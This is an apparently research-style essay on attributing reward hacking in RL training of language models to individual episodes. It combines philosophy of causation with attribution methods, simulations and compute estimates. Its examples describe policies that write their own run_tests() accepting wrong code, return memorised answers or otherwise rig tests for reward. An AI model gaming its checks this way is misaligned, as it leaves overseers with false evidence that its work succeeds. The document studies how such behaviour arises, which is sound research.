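For a trained model, how best to describe the effect depends on what someone wants to know. A developer who plans to stop at step 50 needs to know what made the model find the exploit earlier. Someone studying the final model's disposition has less reason to care, if Jose and Stastny are right that an exploit gets about the same amount of reinforcement whether the model discovers it early or late.

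### When takeover needs many episodes

A trait often takes more than one rewarded exploit to develop. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, the winning exploits had earned reward hundreds of times before onset. Suppose a takeover needs 200 rewarded instances and a run has 230. Deleting any 30 still leaves enough for the run to acquire the trait, but deleting 31 prevents the takeover unless replacements arrive in time. No single episode was necessary, although the run could not have acquired the trait without the episodes as a group.

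If the run had contained exactly 200 instances, every one of them would have been necessary, but with 201, none would have been. This test is a poor way to assign blame because one extra episode can change the result from full responsibility to none.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the usual example, two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. Lewis set such symmetrical cases aside because he had no firm opinion about which events in them were causes. Hitchcock (2007) reports that many other philosophers treat them as counterexamples to the idea that an effect must depend on each of its causes. He found none of the attempts to deal with overdetermination and preemption entirely satisfactory. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) conceded that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails when causes are redundant. Philosophers treat these as awkward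 special cases, but redundant causes are the normal case in training if exploits need hundreds of rewards to take over.

One repair is to judge each cause while imagining changes to the others. If Billy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does his. In the run with 230 instances, we can pick any one instance and imagine 30 of the others gone, which leaves 200 that are all needed. All 230 therefore count as causes, which seems right, but this test doesn't measure how much each one mattered.

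One instance's effect can be measured by how much it changes the trait's probability. Suppose the number of other rewarded instances varies between runs according to a Poisson distribution with a mean of 230. One more instance then changes the outcome only if there are exactly 199 others, which happens in about 0.3 per cent of runs. Removing all the instances lowers the trait's probability from 98 per cent to zero, but 230 such individual effects add up to only about 73 percentage points, so the total effect is not the sum of the separate ones.

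A sharp threshold is a simplification, because early successes make later ones more likely. Deleting a success delays learning until another one occurs. In the earlier two-behaviour example, the average delay is 125 steps for the first success, 90 for the second and only about 6 for the tenth. Early episodes therefore matter more than late ones, even when none of them is indispensable. Whether a delay of 125 steps decides the outcome depends on how close the run was to its end.

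### Which altered run?

To ask whether this run would have lacked the trait is to assume that there is one way it would have gone without the episode. On-policy training makes that hard to specify, beginning with what takes the episode's place. Lewis's later advice was to imagine a cause "completely and cleanly excised from history", but a GRPO episode is part of a group, and its reward affects the advantages of the other responses. Take a lone exploit in a group of eight in which the other seven responses failed:

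| What happens to the exploit | Effect on the update |
|---|---|
| The trainer drops it and recalculates the advantages | None, since all remaining rewards are equal |
| The trainer sets its reward to 0 | None, for the same reason |
| The trainer leaves it out of the update but keeps the old advantages | The seven failures still become less probable |
| An honest success takes its place | The honest solution gets the full advantage of 2.65 |

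These counterfactual questions can have different answers. Jonathan Schaffer's contrastive account of causation fits this well. On his view, a complete causal claim has the form "A rather than B caused C rather than D". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Stealing the cake rather than leaving with nothing made her ill, but stealing it rather than paying for it did not. Similarly, sampling an exploit rather than a failure might make no difference to a run, while sampling an exploit rather than an honest success on the same problem might change the run.

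Lewis argued that when we imagine an event not happening, we should normally keep everything the same until just before it, and accept a small break in the laws of nature to remove it. For training, that means copying the run's state before step 40 and changing only what comes next. It also rules out inferring that if the policy had not sampled the exploit, it must already have been less inclined to do so.

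After step 40, the altered run has slightly different weights, and so slightly different probabilities for every later token. A researcher could draw new random numbers for the rest of the run, and some continuations would acquire the trait while others would not. The researcher could then estimate how likely the trait is after the alteration, but could not determine whether the episode caused the trait in this particular run.

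Or the researcher could reuse the original random numbers. If the software repeats runs bit for bit, only one altered run is possible, so the answer is definite. But that answer can depend on details unrelated to the episode.

Suppose that at some later point the next token could be A, B or C, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent in the original run and 40, 30 and 30 per cent after the deletion. A simple sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1, then adds up the probabilities in vocabulary order until the total exceeds that number. If the number is 0.45, the original run selects A. The altered run selects B if the vocabulary order is A, B, C, because A now covers only the numbers up to 0.4 and B covers those from 0.4 to 0.7. If the order is A, C, B, it selects C. Both orders give every token the right probability. But if C leads to another exploit and B doesn't, whether the altered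 run acquires the trait could depend on the order of the vocabulary.

Such switches are common even after a tiny change. Suppose the deletion moves only one ten-thousandth of the probability from some tokens to others at each position. With 256 responses of 500 tokens, one step samples 128,000 tokens, so at least a dozen or so would switch in the next step. After a switch, the rest of the response can diverge. A random number that once decided between "for" and "while" may now decide between two variable names, so fixing the random numbers no longer fixes any recognizable choice. After a few updates, the two runs have little in common except their prompts and grader.

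The same difficulty affects later exploits in the original run. If the first success raises the exploit's odds by 39 per cent, as in the two-behaviour example, then about 72 per cent of the exploits sampled immediately afterwards would have appeared anyway. But nothing in an individual episode shows whether its exploit is one of them.

Lewis accepted some vagueness of this kind. Counterfactuals depend on which possible world is most like ours, and he thought the vagueness of that comparison carries over to causation. For events that involve chance, he later replaced "the effect would not have happened" with a claim about how probable the effect would have been. In training, this means choosing what to keep the same (the prompt schedule is a natural choice), resampling everything else, and reporting the share of continuations with the trait. Whether this run would have lacked the trait then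 becomes a question about probabilities. At 0.001 instances per step, the best available answer is that 77 per cent of continuations lack it.

### Small events and large outcomes

Economists encountered a related problem in the history of technology. A track gauge is more useful to a railway when more connecting railways use it, so a gauge that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) showed how "random" events can lock an economy into a technology that may not be the most efficient, and that no one could have predicted from the usual knowledge of supply and demand. According to *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, Arthur treated the small events as random, and feedback magnified the early fluctuations they caused. In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small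 Events*, Arthur stressed that such events are "not always averaged away".

A toy market makes the comparison with training easier. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to prefer technology A or technology B. They buy the one they prefer until either technology leads by three sales, after which every buyer chooses the leader. It takes nine buyers on average to reach that lead, and each technology wins half the time.

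Suppose the first three buyers all prefer A. A's chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to 67, then 83, then 100, so each buyer raises it by the same amount. If the second buyer had preferred B instead, A would have led by only one sale after three buyers, and its chance of winning would have been 67 per cent.

In this market we can go further than probabilities if the buyers are already standing in a queue, because we can change the second buyer's preference and leave everyone else in place. If the next four buyers all prefer B, then B wins, so A's victory did depend on the second buyer. If the next two prefer A, it didn't. The question has a definite answer because the later buyers and their preferences exist independently of what happens earlier. In on-policy training, the prompts can be queued in advance but the later episodes can't, because the altered policy has to generate them.

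The market example also shows that the cause depends on what is being explained. One technology or the other was bound to take over because of how buyers respond to a lead, not because of any particular buyer, but the first three buyers explain why it was A rather than B. Likewise, a flaw in the grader explains why an exploit spreads once the policy finds it, while an individual episode may explain why it spread in this run, or why it spread at step 60 rather than step 200.

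### Is it meaningless to blame an episode?

A sceptic could argue that singling out an episode is meaningless because the altered run is not well defined and another episode would often have had the same effect. All 76,800 episodes of a 300-step run can also affect the final weights, so the choice of one may reflect the investigator more than the training. Lewis gives this last point some support. He wanted a concept of causation that covers all of an event's causes alike, and he did not explain how people pick out "the" cause, a practice he called "invidious discrimination".

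People tend to pick something unusual as the cause. If a gardener fails to water someone's flowers and they die, people blame the gardener. The flowers would also have survived if the Queen of England had watered them, but nobody expected her to. An exploit stands out among ordinary attempts at a programming problem in much the same way.

In the example, the sceptic is right that the episode has little practical importance if exploits arrive at 0.1 per step or takeover needs hundreds of them, because deleting one then makes almost no difference to the final model. But at 0.001 per step, deleting the exploit lowers the trait's probability from 100 to 23 per cent, while deleting another episode from step 40 would leave it at or near 100, so the sceptic is wrong. That difference doesn't depend on anyone's interests or expectations. Nor does it depend on knowing exactly how the altered run would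 go, because the 77-point drop describes many possible continuations rather than a single one.

Chance in the rest of the run doesn't undermine this either, because a cause doesn't have to guarantee its effect. Lewis's example was a bomb that explodes if a Geiger counter registers enough clicks from a radioactive source within ten minutes. If it explodes, whoever set it up caused the explosion, even though there might have been too few clicks. In a variation, someone turns a dial that sets how many clicks are needed, making an explosion much more likely. Turning the dial was a cause of the explosion, even though the bomb might have gone off anyway. Lewis's revised definition requires only that the effect would have been much less probable without the cause. At 0.001 exploits per step, the episode at step 40 easily meets that condition. At 0.1, it doesn't meet it directly, and counts as a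 cause of the trait only through the chain of short links.

But an episode can raise the probability of a trait without causing it. In another version of the rock-throwing story, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Billy and Suzy throw at the same time, and Billy's throw raises the chance that the bottle breaks from 50 to 95 per cent. Billy misses and Suzy hits, so Billy's throw made the outcome more likely but didn't cause it.

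An exploit's effect can die out in the same way. Suppose an exploit at step 40 makes further exploits more likely, but training on other problems cancels the effect by step 100, and the policy rediscovers the exploit from scratch at step 200. The early episode raised the trait's probability when it happened, but it didn't cause the trait. Under Luke Fenton-Glynn's definition of actual causation, an event is a cause only if it still raises the probability of the outcome when combined with what happened afterwards. Billy's throw fails this test once his miss is included, as does the early exploit once its disappearance by step 100 is included. Applying the definition therefore requires a record of the policy's propensity to exploit between the early episode and the appearance of the trait. Someone who knew only that there was an exploit at step 40 and a trait at step 300 would wrongly attribute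 the trait to the episode at step 40.

A cause can also lower the probability of its effect. Suppose Billy is a better shot than Suzy and will almost certainly throw at a bottle if she doesn't. By throwing first, Suzy lowers the chance that the bottle breaks from 81 to 54.5 per cent, but her throw breaks it. In training, an early success with an unreliable exploit could keep the policy from finding a more reliable one that it would probably have found otherwise. If the policy still uses the unreliable exploit at the end of training, the episode that started it caused the reward hacking even though it made reward hacking less likely.

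Hitchcock argues that the most troubling counterexamples of this kind threaten only theories of what actually caused what, not claims about what tends to cause what. A researcher can therefore measure how an episode changes the trait's probability without first settling whether the episode actually caused the trait, as long as they keep the two claims separate when reporting the result.

One could also reply to the sceptic that an episode can be a cause of a trait, but the training recipe usually explains the trait better. Hitchcock has also argued that people care about causes because they want to know which interventions would produce the results they want. A developer can repair a grader, change the prompts or lower the learning rate, but can't choose which rare responses the next seed will produce.

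At 0.1 exploits per step, this reply is hard to dispute. Practically every run acquires the trait, so the episode at step 40 explains only when it appeared. In the table, halving the rate at which exploits appear still leaves practically every run with the trait, and even a tenfold cut leaves 95 per cent of runs with it, so the developer has to stop the grader from rewarding the exploit. The reply also holds when a takeover needs hundreds of episodes, because the useful intervention is then a rule that applies to all of them, such as screening out flagged exploits, and that rule is part of the recipe.

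At a rate of 0.001 per step, the recipe is still the right thing to fix, and halving the rate would lower the share of runs with the trait from 26 to 14 per cent. But the recipe can't explain why this run acquired the trait when another run with the same recipe did not. The explanation must be something that differed between the two runs, which here is a single episode.

A trait can also be explained by a prompt, which is more specific than the training recipe but less specific than a single episode. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to identify individual prompts on which hacking is especially likely to spread to the rest of training. A prompt can appear in every run, whatever the seed, so a researcher can remove it, train several new models and compare how often they acquire the trait. To test the effect of an episode, the researcher has to start from a saved copy of the one run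 in which it occurred.

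## What do attribution methods measure when training is random?

Attribution means assigning responsibility for a model's behaviour to particular training data. Most methods start from leave-one-out retraining, which compares a model trained on all the data with one trained without a particular example:

effect of removing z = m(model trained without z) − m(model trained with z)

Here m is whatever the researcher measures, such as the error on a test question or the rate of an exploit. Retraining a model for every example would take too much compute, so most methods estimate the difference from gradients, which show how training on each example moves the weights.

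With random training, both terms depend on the seed, so the formula doesn't define a single number. Attribution methods handle this differently, so they measure different things.

| Method | What it estimates | What it holds fixed | Can later episodes change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged leave-one-out | Average effect of one example over many retrained models | The rest of the dataset | Not applicable, as all the data exist in advance |
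| Distributional attribution | Change in the whole spread of outcomes over many retrained models | The rest of the dataset | Not applicable |
| Single-run attribution | Effect on one particular model | The rest of the dataset, initial weights and data order | Not applicable |
| Local score | Effect on the policy after the current round of updates | The episodes of that round | No |
| Multi-round influence | Effect on the policy several rounds later | The recorded run, apart from small changes | Partly |
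| Simulation | Behaviour over many simulated runs | The recipe and the learned rules of spread | Yes, but only as broad categories |

### Averages and distributions over many runs

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured how much a training example's effect stands out from the randomness of training. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 photographs, with and without each training image. They trained each version ten times and used the last five checkpoints of each run. For each pair of training and test images, they tested whether the average effect differed from zero.

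With random initial weights, the p-value averaged 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs, so most effects could not be distinguished from noise. When only the data order varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.49. Some pairs had stable effects in most of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs.

The test probably overstated the noise for the photographs, because p-values should average only 0.5 even if every effect were exactly zero. It compared every model trained with an image to every model trained without it, including models with different initial weights. Comparing only models that started from the same weights would probably have made small effects easier to detect.

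Nguyen and colleagues also checked several gradient-based estimates against real retraining. The estimated averages didn't correlate with the true ones, but they did correlate with the effect of one extra training step on an example, a much smaller change than leaving that example out of the whole run.

An average can also hide part of what an example does. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore define influence by comparing whole distributions:

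influence of z = D(outcomes of training with z, outcomes of training without z)

The outcomes are measurements on models from many runs, and D is any measure of how two distributions differ. D can be the difference in their means or variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another changed the distribution of predictions most. The second removal shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. The researchers also identified handwritten digits whose removal would make runs more consistent, and confirmed this by retraining without them.

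For a trait that each run either has or lacks, the mean is enough, because the share of runs with the trait determines the whole distribution. Spread matters for traits that vary by degree and for the timing of exploits. Suppose removing some prompts leaves an exploit's average onset at step 150 but widens the range from 140–160 to 50–250. A developer who planned to stop at step 100 would have avoided the exploit before the change, but now some runs would develop it before then.

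Earlier studies found that influence estimates often fail to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this comparison is noisy rather than invalid, because removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of training outcomes so little that detecting the change takes many runs.

Their definition applies only to data that a researcher can remove from every run. That includes a prompt, or a class of episodes that a rule can identify in any run, but not a single reinforcement learning episode.

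### One run with its randomness fixed

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, take the opposite approach and attribute the behaviour of one particular model. They start by splitting the expected error of any prediction about a retrained model into two parts:

average squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance between runs

No attribution method can reduce the variation that comes from the seed rather than the data. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by fixing the initial weights, the data order and all other randomness in training. The same data then always produce the same model, so whether a particular run would have lacked a trait without certain data has a definite answer.

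Their method gives each training example a weight that multiplies its contribution to training. The weight is 1 in the original run and 0 if a researcher removes the example. MAGIC calculates how the final measurement would respond to a tiny change in each weight, by differentiating through the entire training run, and then extrapolates in a straight line:

predicted m = original m − sum of ∂m/∂w_i over the removed examples

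*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that one set of these derivatives is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing random 1 per cent subsets of the training data and retraining. For an image classifier, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. Averaging such predictions over many seeds would estimate the average effect of the data on new models.

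The straight-line extrapolation works only if training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in the data roughly doubles its effect. On-policy sampling breaks this condition. If the random numbers are fixed, a small enough change in the weights switches no tokens, so the derivative includes no effect on later episodes. Deleting a whole episode is a larger change that does alter later episodes, so the derivative would describe the wrong run, one that keeps training on the old episodes. Ilyas and Engstrom trained on fixed datasets, where this problem doesn't arise.

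### Scoring episodes within one round

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by looking at one round of reinforcement learning at a time. They use PPO, which collects a batch of experience and then takes several optimization steps on it. The score of record i in the batch is

I_i = sum over the round's steps j of ∇f(θ_j) · u_ij

where θ_j is the set of weights at step j, u_ij is the direction in which the record pushes them, and f is the behaviour of interest. For example, f can be the log-probability of an action or an estimate of how well the policy performs. A positive score means that the record pushed the policy towards more of f.

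Records with very negative scores often had badly estimated advantages, so the trainer was reinforcing poor actions or discouraging good ones. Hu, Wu and colleagues built a filter that removes many of the negatively scored records before each round's update. With the filter, the policy needed 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds to match ordinary training across several standard control and navigation tasks. When they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to produce less toxic text, the filter cut the total running time to about a quarter. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies the same idea to PPO training of language models.

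These gains show that the scores help choose data for the next update. Because the filter recalculates its scores every round, the gains don't establish that a score can identify the early episode that caused a final trait. Hu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation".

Suppose that in the programming environment where the policy can write its own run_tests(), 1 per cent of responses include this function and one in 100 of those functions accepts wrong code. An exploit then appears once in 10,000 responses.

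1. At step 40, the policy solves a problem correctly and adds a harmless run_tests(). The response earns full reward, and the update multiplies the odds of writing such a function by 1.39, as a lone success did in the two-behaviour example.
2. Over the next few steps, the policy writes its own tests more often, and they are nearly all harmless.
3. At step 50, one of the additional functions accepts wrong code. Every other response in its group fails, so the trainer reinforces the exploit strongly.
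4. More exploits follow, and by step 300 the policy rigs most of its tests.

A local score at step 40 can describe the next update perfectly. The update makes correct solutions slightly more likely, so if f is the rate of correct solutions, the episode counts as helpful. The update also increases the propensity to exploit from 1 to about 1.4 in 10,000. With 256 episodes per step, this raises the chance of seeing an exploit within ten steps from 23 to 30 per cent. But the score is the same whether or not an exploit turns up at step 50, because it depends only on data that exist at step 40.

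### Following the effect over several rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define a version of leave-one-out that includes what the local score misses. It removes one sample from the update that used it, lets the rest of training continue with whatever the changed policies sample, and compares the final policies. To estimate the result without retraining, they track a small change in the weights, Δ, from one update to the next:

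Δ after an update = A × Δ before the update + B × Δ at the start of the round

The matrix A describes how an update on the same data would enlarge or shrink the change. B accounts for changes in sampling. It weights the update from each later sample by how much more or less likely the change would have made that sample.

Whether a sample appears harmful or helpful can depend on how many rounds its effect is measured over. In a simulated lunar landing, Liu and colleagues found samples that looked harmful over one round but helped over several.

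They tested the estimates on two simulated robots. They removed groups of samples, retrained over two rounds with new episodes in the second, and compared the actual effects with the predictions. A local method's predictions had rank correlations of 0.06 and 0.14 with the actual effects. Using A alone gave 0.19 and 0.22, and adding B changed neither correlation by more than 0.001.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the sampling term is often small enough to ignore, but leave open when it might dominate. Reward exploits are a likely exception. With two rounds, a changed policy has only one chance to collect different data, and a simulated robot's movements are not rare discoveries that transform later training. B also reweights only samples from the original run, so it can't represent an exploit that appears only in the altered run. Even the best correlations, about 0.2, leave most of the differences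 between groups of samples unexplained.

Estimates this weak can still improve training. With a filter based on A alone, PPO reached the same performance as standard PPO in 43 per cent fewer episodes on average. The method looks at most five rounds ahead and then retrains on the recorded episodes that remain, so its success isn't evidence about changed sampling either.

### Testing attribution against a planted cause

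Researchers can check attribution in GRPO by planting a behaviour, because they then know which episodes received extra reward. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ten examples that linked the nonsense words "frobnitz" and "QZXBT", then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps under each of three seeds. During the first 200 steps, a randomly chosen half of the responses could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT". After training, the three models produced the word on 100, 40 and 70 per cent of 20 test prompts.

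Several established attribution methods mostly found the steps in which the policy learned anything at all. They picked out the steps that contained the boosted episodes at more than four times the chance rate, but ranking steps by gradient size, without any reference to "QZXBT", worked about equally well, and under two seeds it matched or beat the best method. GRPO needs differences in reward within a group to make an update, and a bonus creates those differences.

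Nautiyal also scored individual responses at step 100 to see whether those with "QZXBT" ranked above others from the same group. A ranking score of 0.5 is chance, and the figures below account for each response's probability under the policy.

| Seed | Ranking by gradient direction | Ranking by gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Someone who saw only seed 0 would conclude that direction is useless, while someone who saw only seed 1 would conclude that direction works and size doesn't. Even without retraining, a new set of responses from the same seed 1 checkpoint lowered the score for direction from 0.62 to 0.53, which is not clearly better than chance.

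The training logs hadn't kept the text of the original episodes, so Nautiyal scored newly generated ones. By step 100, between 82 and 93 per cent of these contained "QZXBT". The per-response test therefore measures whether a method detects the behaviour in a policy that has already learned it, which is easier than finding the episodes that taught it. The gradient of the word itself did point in a consistent direction under all three seeds, although the gradient of the whole response often hid this.

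### Simulating other training runs

Simulation can include the feedback that gradient scores leave out, because each simulated step draws new outcomes from the changed policy. The approach goes back to *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023). According to Deng and colleagues, *Simfluence* uses a simple step-by-step process to model how training examples affect one another, and predicts how the loss on a test example would change over an untried training sequence.

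SimHack applies this approach to reward exploits. Deng and colleagues also use its fitted parameters to identify which prompts spread exploits. They rank prompts by β, which measures how strongly reinforcing an exploit on one prompt directly promotes exploits on the others.

The three top-ranked prompts pose unrelated problems: counting the ways to colour a grid, finding the fewest steps to produce a text, and joining strings in a loop. In the grid example, the policy wrote code that returns memorized answers for three grid sizes and 0 for everything else. The policy also used shortcuts in the other two examples, and in one of them its code returned the input almost unchanged. The prompts where the policy exploits most often don't necessarily rank highest, because an exploit on one prompt may not carry over to the rest.

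The introduction to the SimHack paper says that later training runs confirmed the value of both choosing prompt orders and identifying high-risk prompts. The only such runs in the paper used the four selected prompt orders, and onset came about twice as late as with ordinary orders. Deng and colleagues report no run that removed or postponed the prompts with the highest β, so the ranking of individual prompts is untested.

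The reference runs for each environment all used the same prompt order, so prompts that shared a step in one run shared it in every run. The simulator can separate their effects only through chance differences in the sampled outcomes, and it may attribute to one prompt exploits that spread because of another prompt in the same step. Removing the 50 highest-ranked prompts in ten runs, and 50 prompts with similar initial exploit rates in ten others, would test whether β adds any information beyond the initial exploit rate.

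Even a validated ranking would attribute exploits to prompts, not to episodes. SimHack also treats all exploits on one prompt as interchangeable. It could simulate a run many times with and without the run's first exploit, with very little compute, but it couldn't distinguish an exploit from which the policy learned a general method from one that worked by accident.

### Training with and without a class of episodes

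Real training runs can measure how much a kind of episode changes the probability of a trait. The comparison needs a rule that recognises the same kind of episode in any run:

1. Choose a class, such as rewarded exploits before step 100.
2. Train one set of models normally, each with a new seed.
3. Train a second set in which the trainer discards every episode in the class before it calculates advantages. The changed policy generates all later episodes.
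4. Train a third set in which the trainer discards the same number of other episodes, to check whether the loss of data alone has an effect.
5. Compare the shares of runs that end with the trait.

Discarding only the early rewarded exploits is more informative than discarding all of them throughout training. Discarding all of them should prevent most exploitation, as the screening runs of Wong and colleagues already suggest. If only the early ones are discarded and just as many runs acquire the trait, later exploits replaced the early ones, and the early ones affected only when the trait appeared. If fewer runs acquire it, the early exploits had a lasting effect.

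Nautiyal reports a small version of this experiment, from earlier runs with the bonus available throughout training. Removing the boosted episodes and retraining lowered the rate of "QZXBT" by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points under the three seeds. Removing the same number of random episodes did not change the rate at all under any seed. That is surprising when the seed matters so much, so the runs may have kept much of the later randomness fixed. Nautiyal also notes that he could no longer audit these runs.

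The number of runs needed depends mainly on how large an effect the class has. The table assumes a trait that is either present or absent, a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It uses Deng and colleagues' average of about 49 GPU-hours per run of the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Runs with the trait, normal training | Runs with the trait, class discarded | Runs per set | GPU-hours for two sets |
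|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 12 | 1,200 |
| 26% | 0% | 30 | 2,900 |
| 80% | 50% | 45 | 4,400 |
| 80% | 70% | 310 | 30,000 |

The third set of runs increases the total by half. Detecting the smallest effect in the table would take more than three times the computing time of all Deng and colleagues' runs, so a small research group would have enough computing time to detect large effects but not small ones. The effect of a single episode is usually too small to detect in practice. In the earlier example where a takeover needed 200 rewards, one more exploit changed the outcome in about 0.3 per cent of runs, and detecting that effect would take tens of thousands of runs per set.

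Researchers can save some compute by branching. A normal run and its altered version are identical until the first episode in the class appears, so they can share that part of training, and a run that never produces such an episode needs no altered version. If the class is an exploit that appears at a rate of 0.001 per step, about three quarters of 300-step runs never produce it, so a set of 30 normal runs would need only about eight altered versions.
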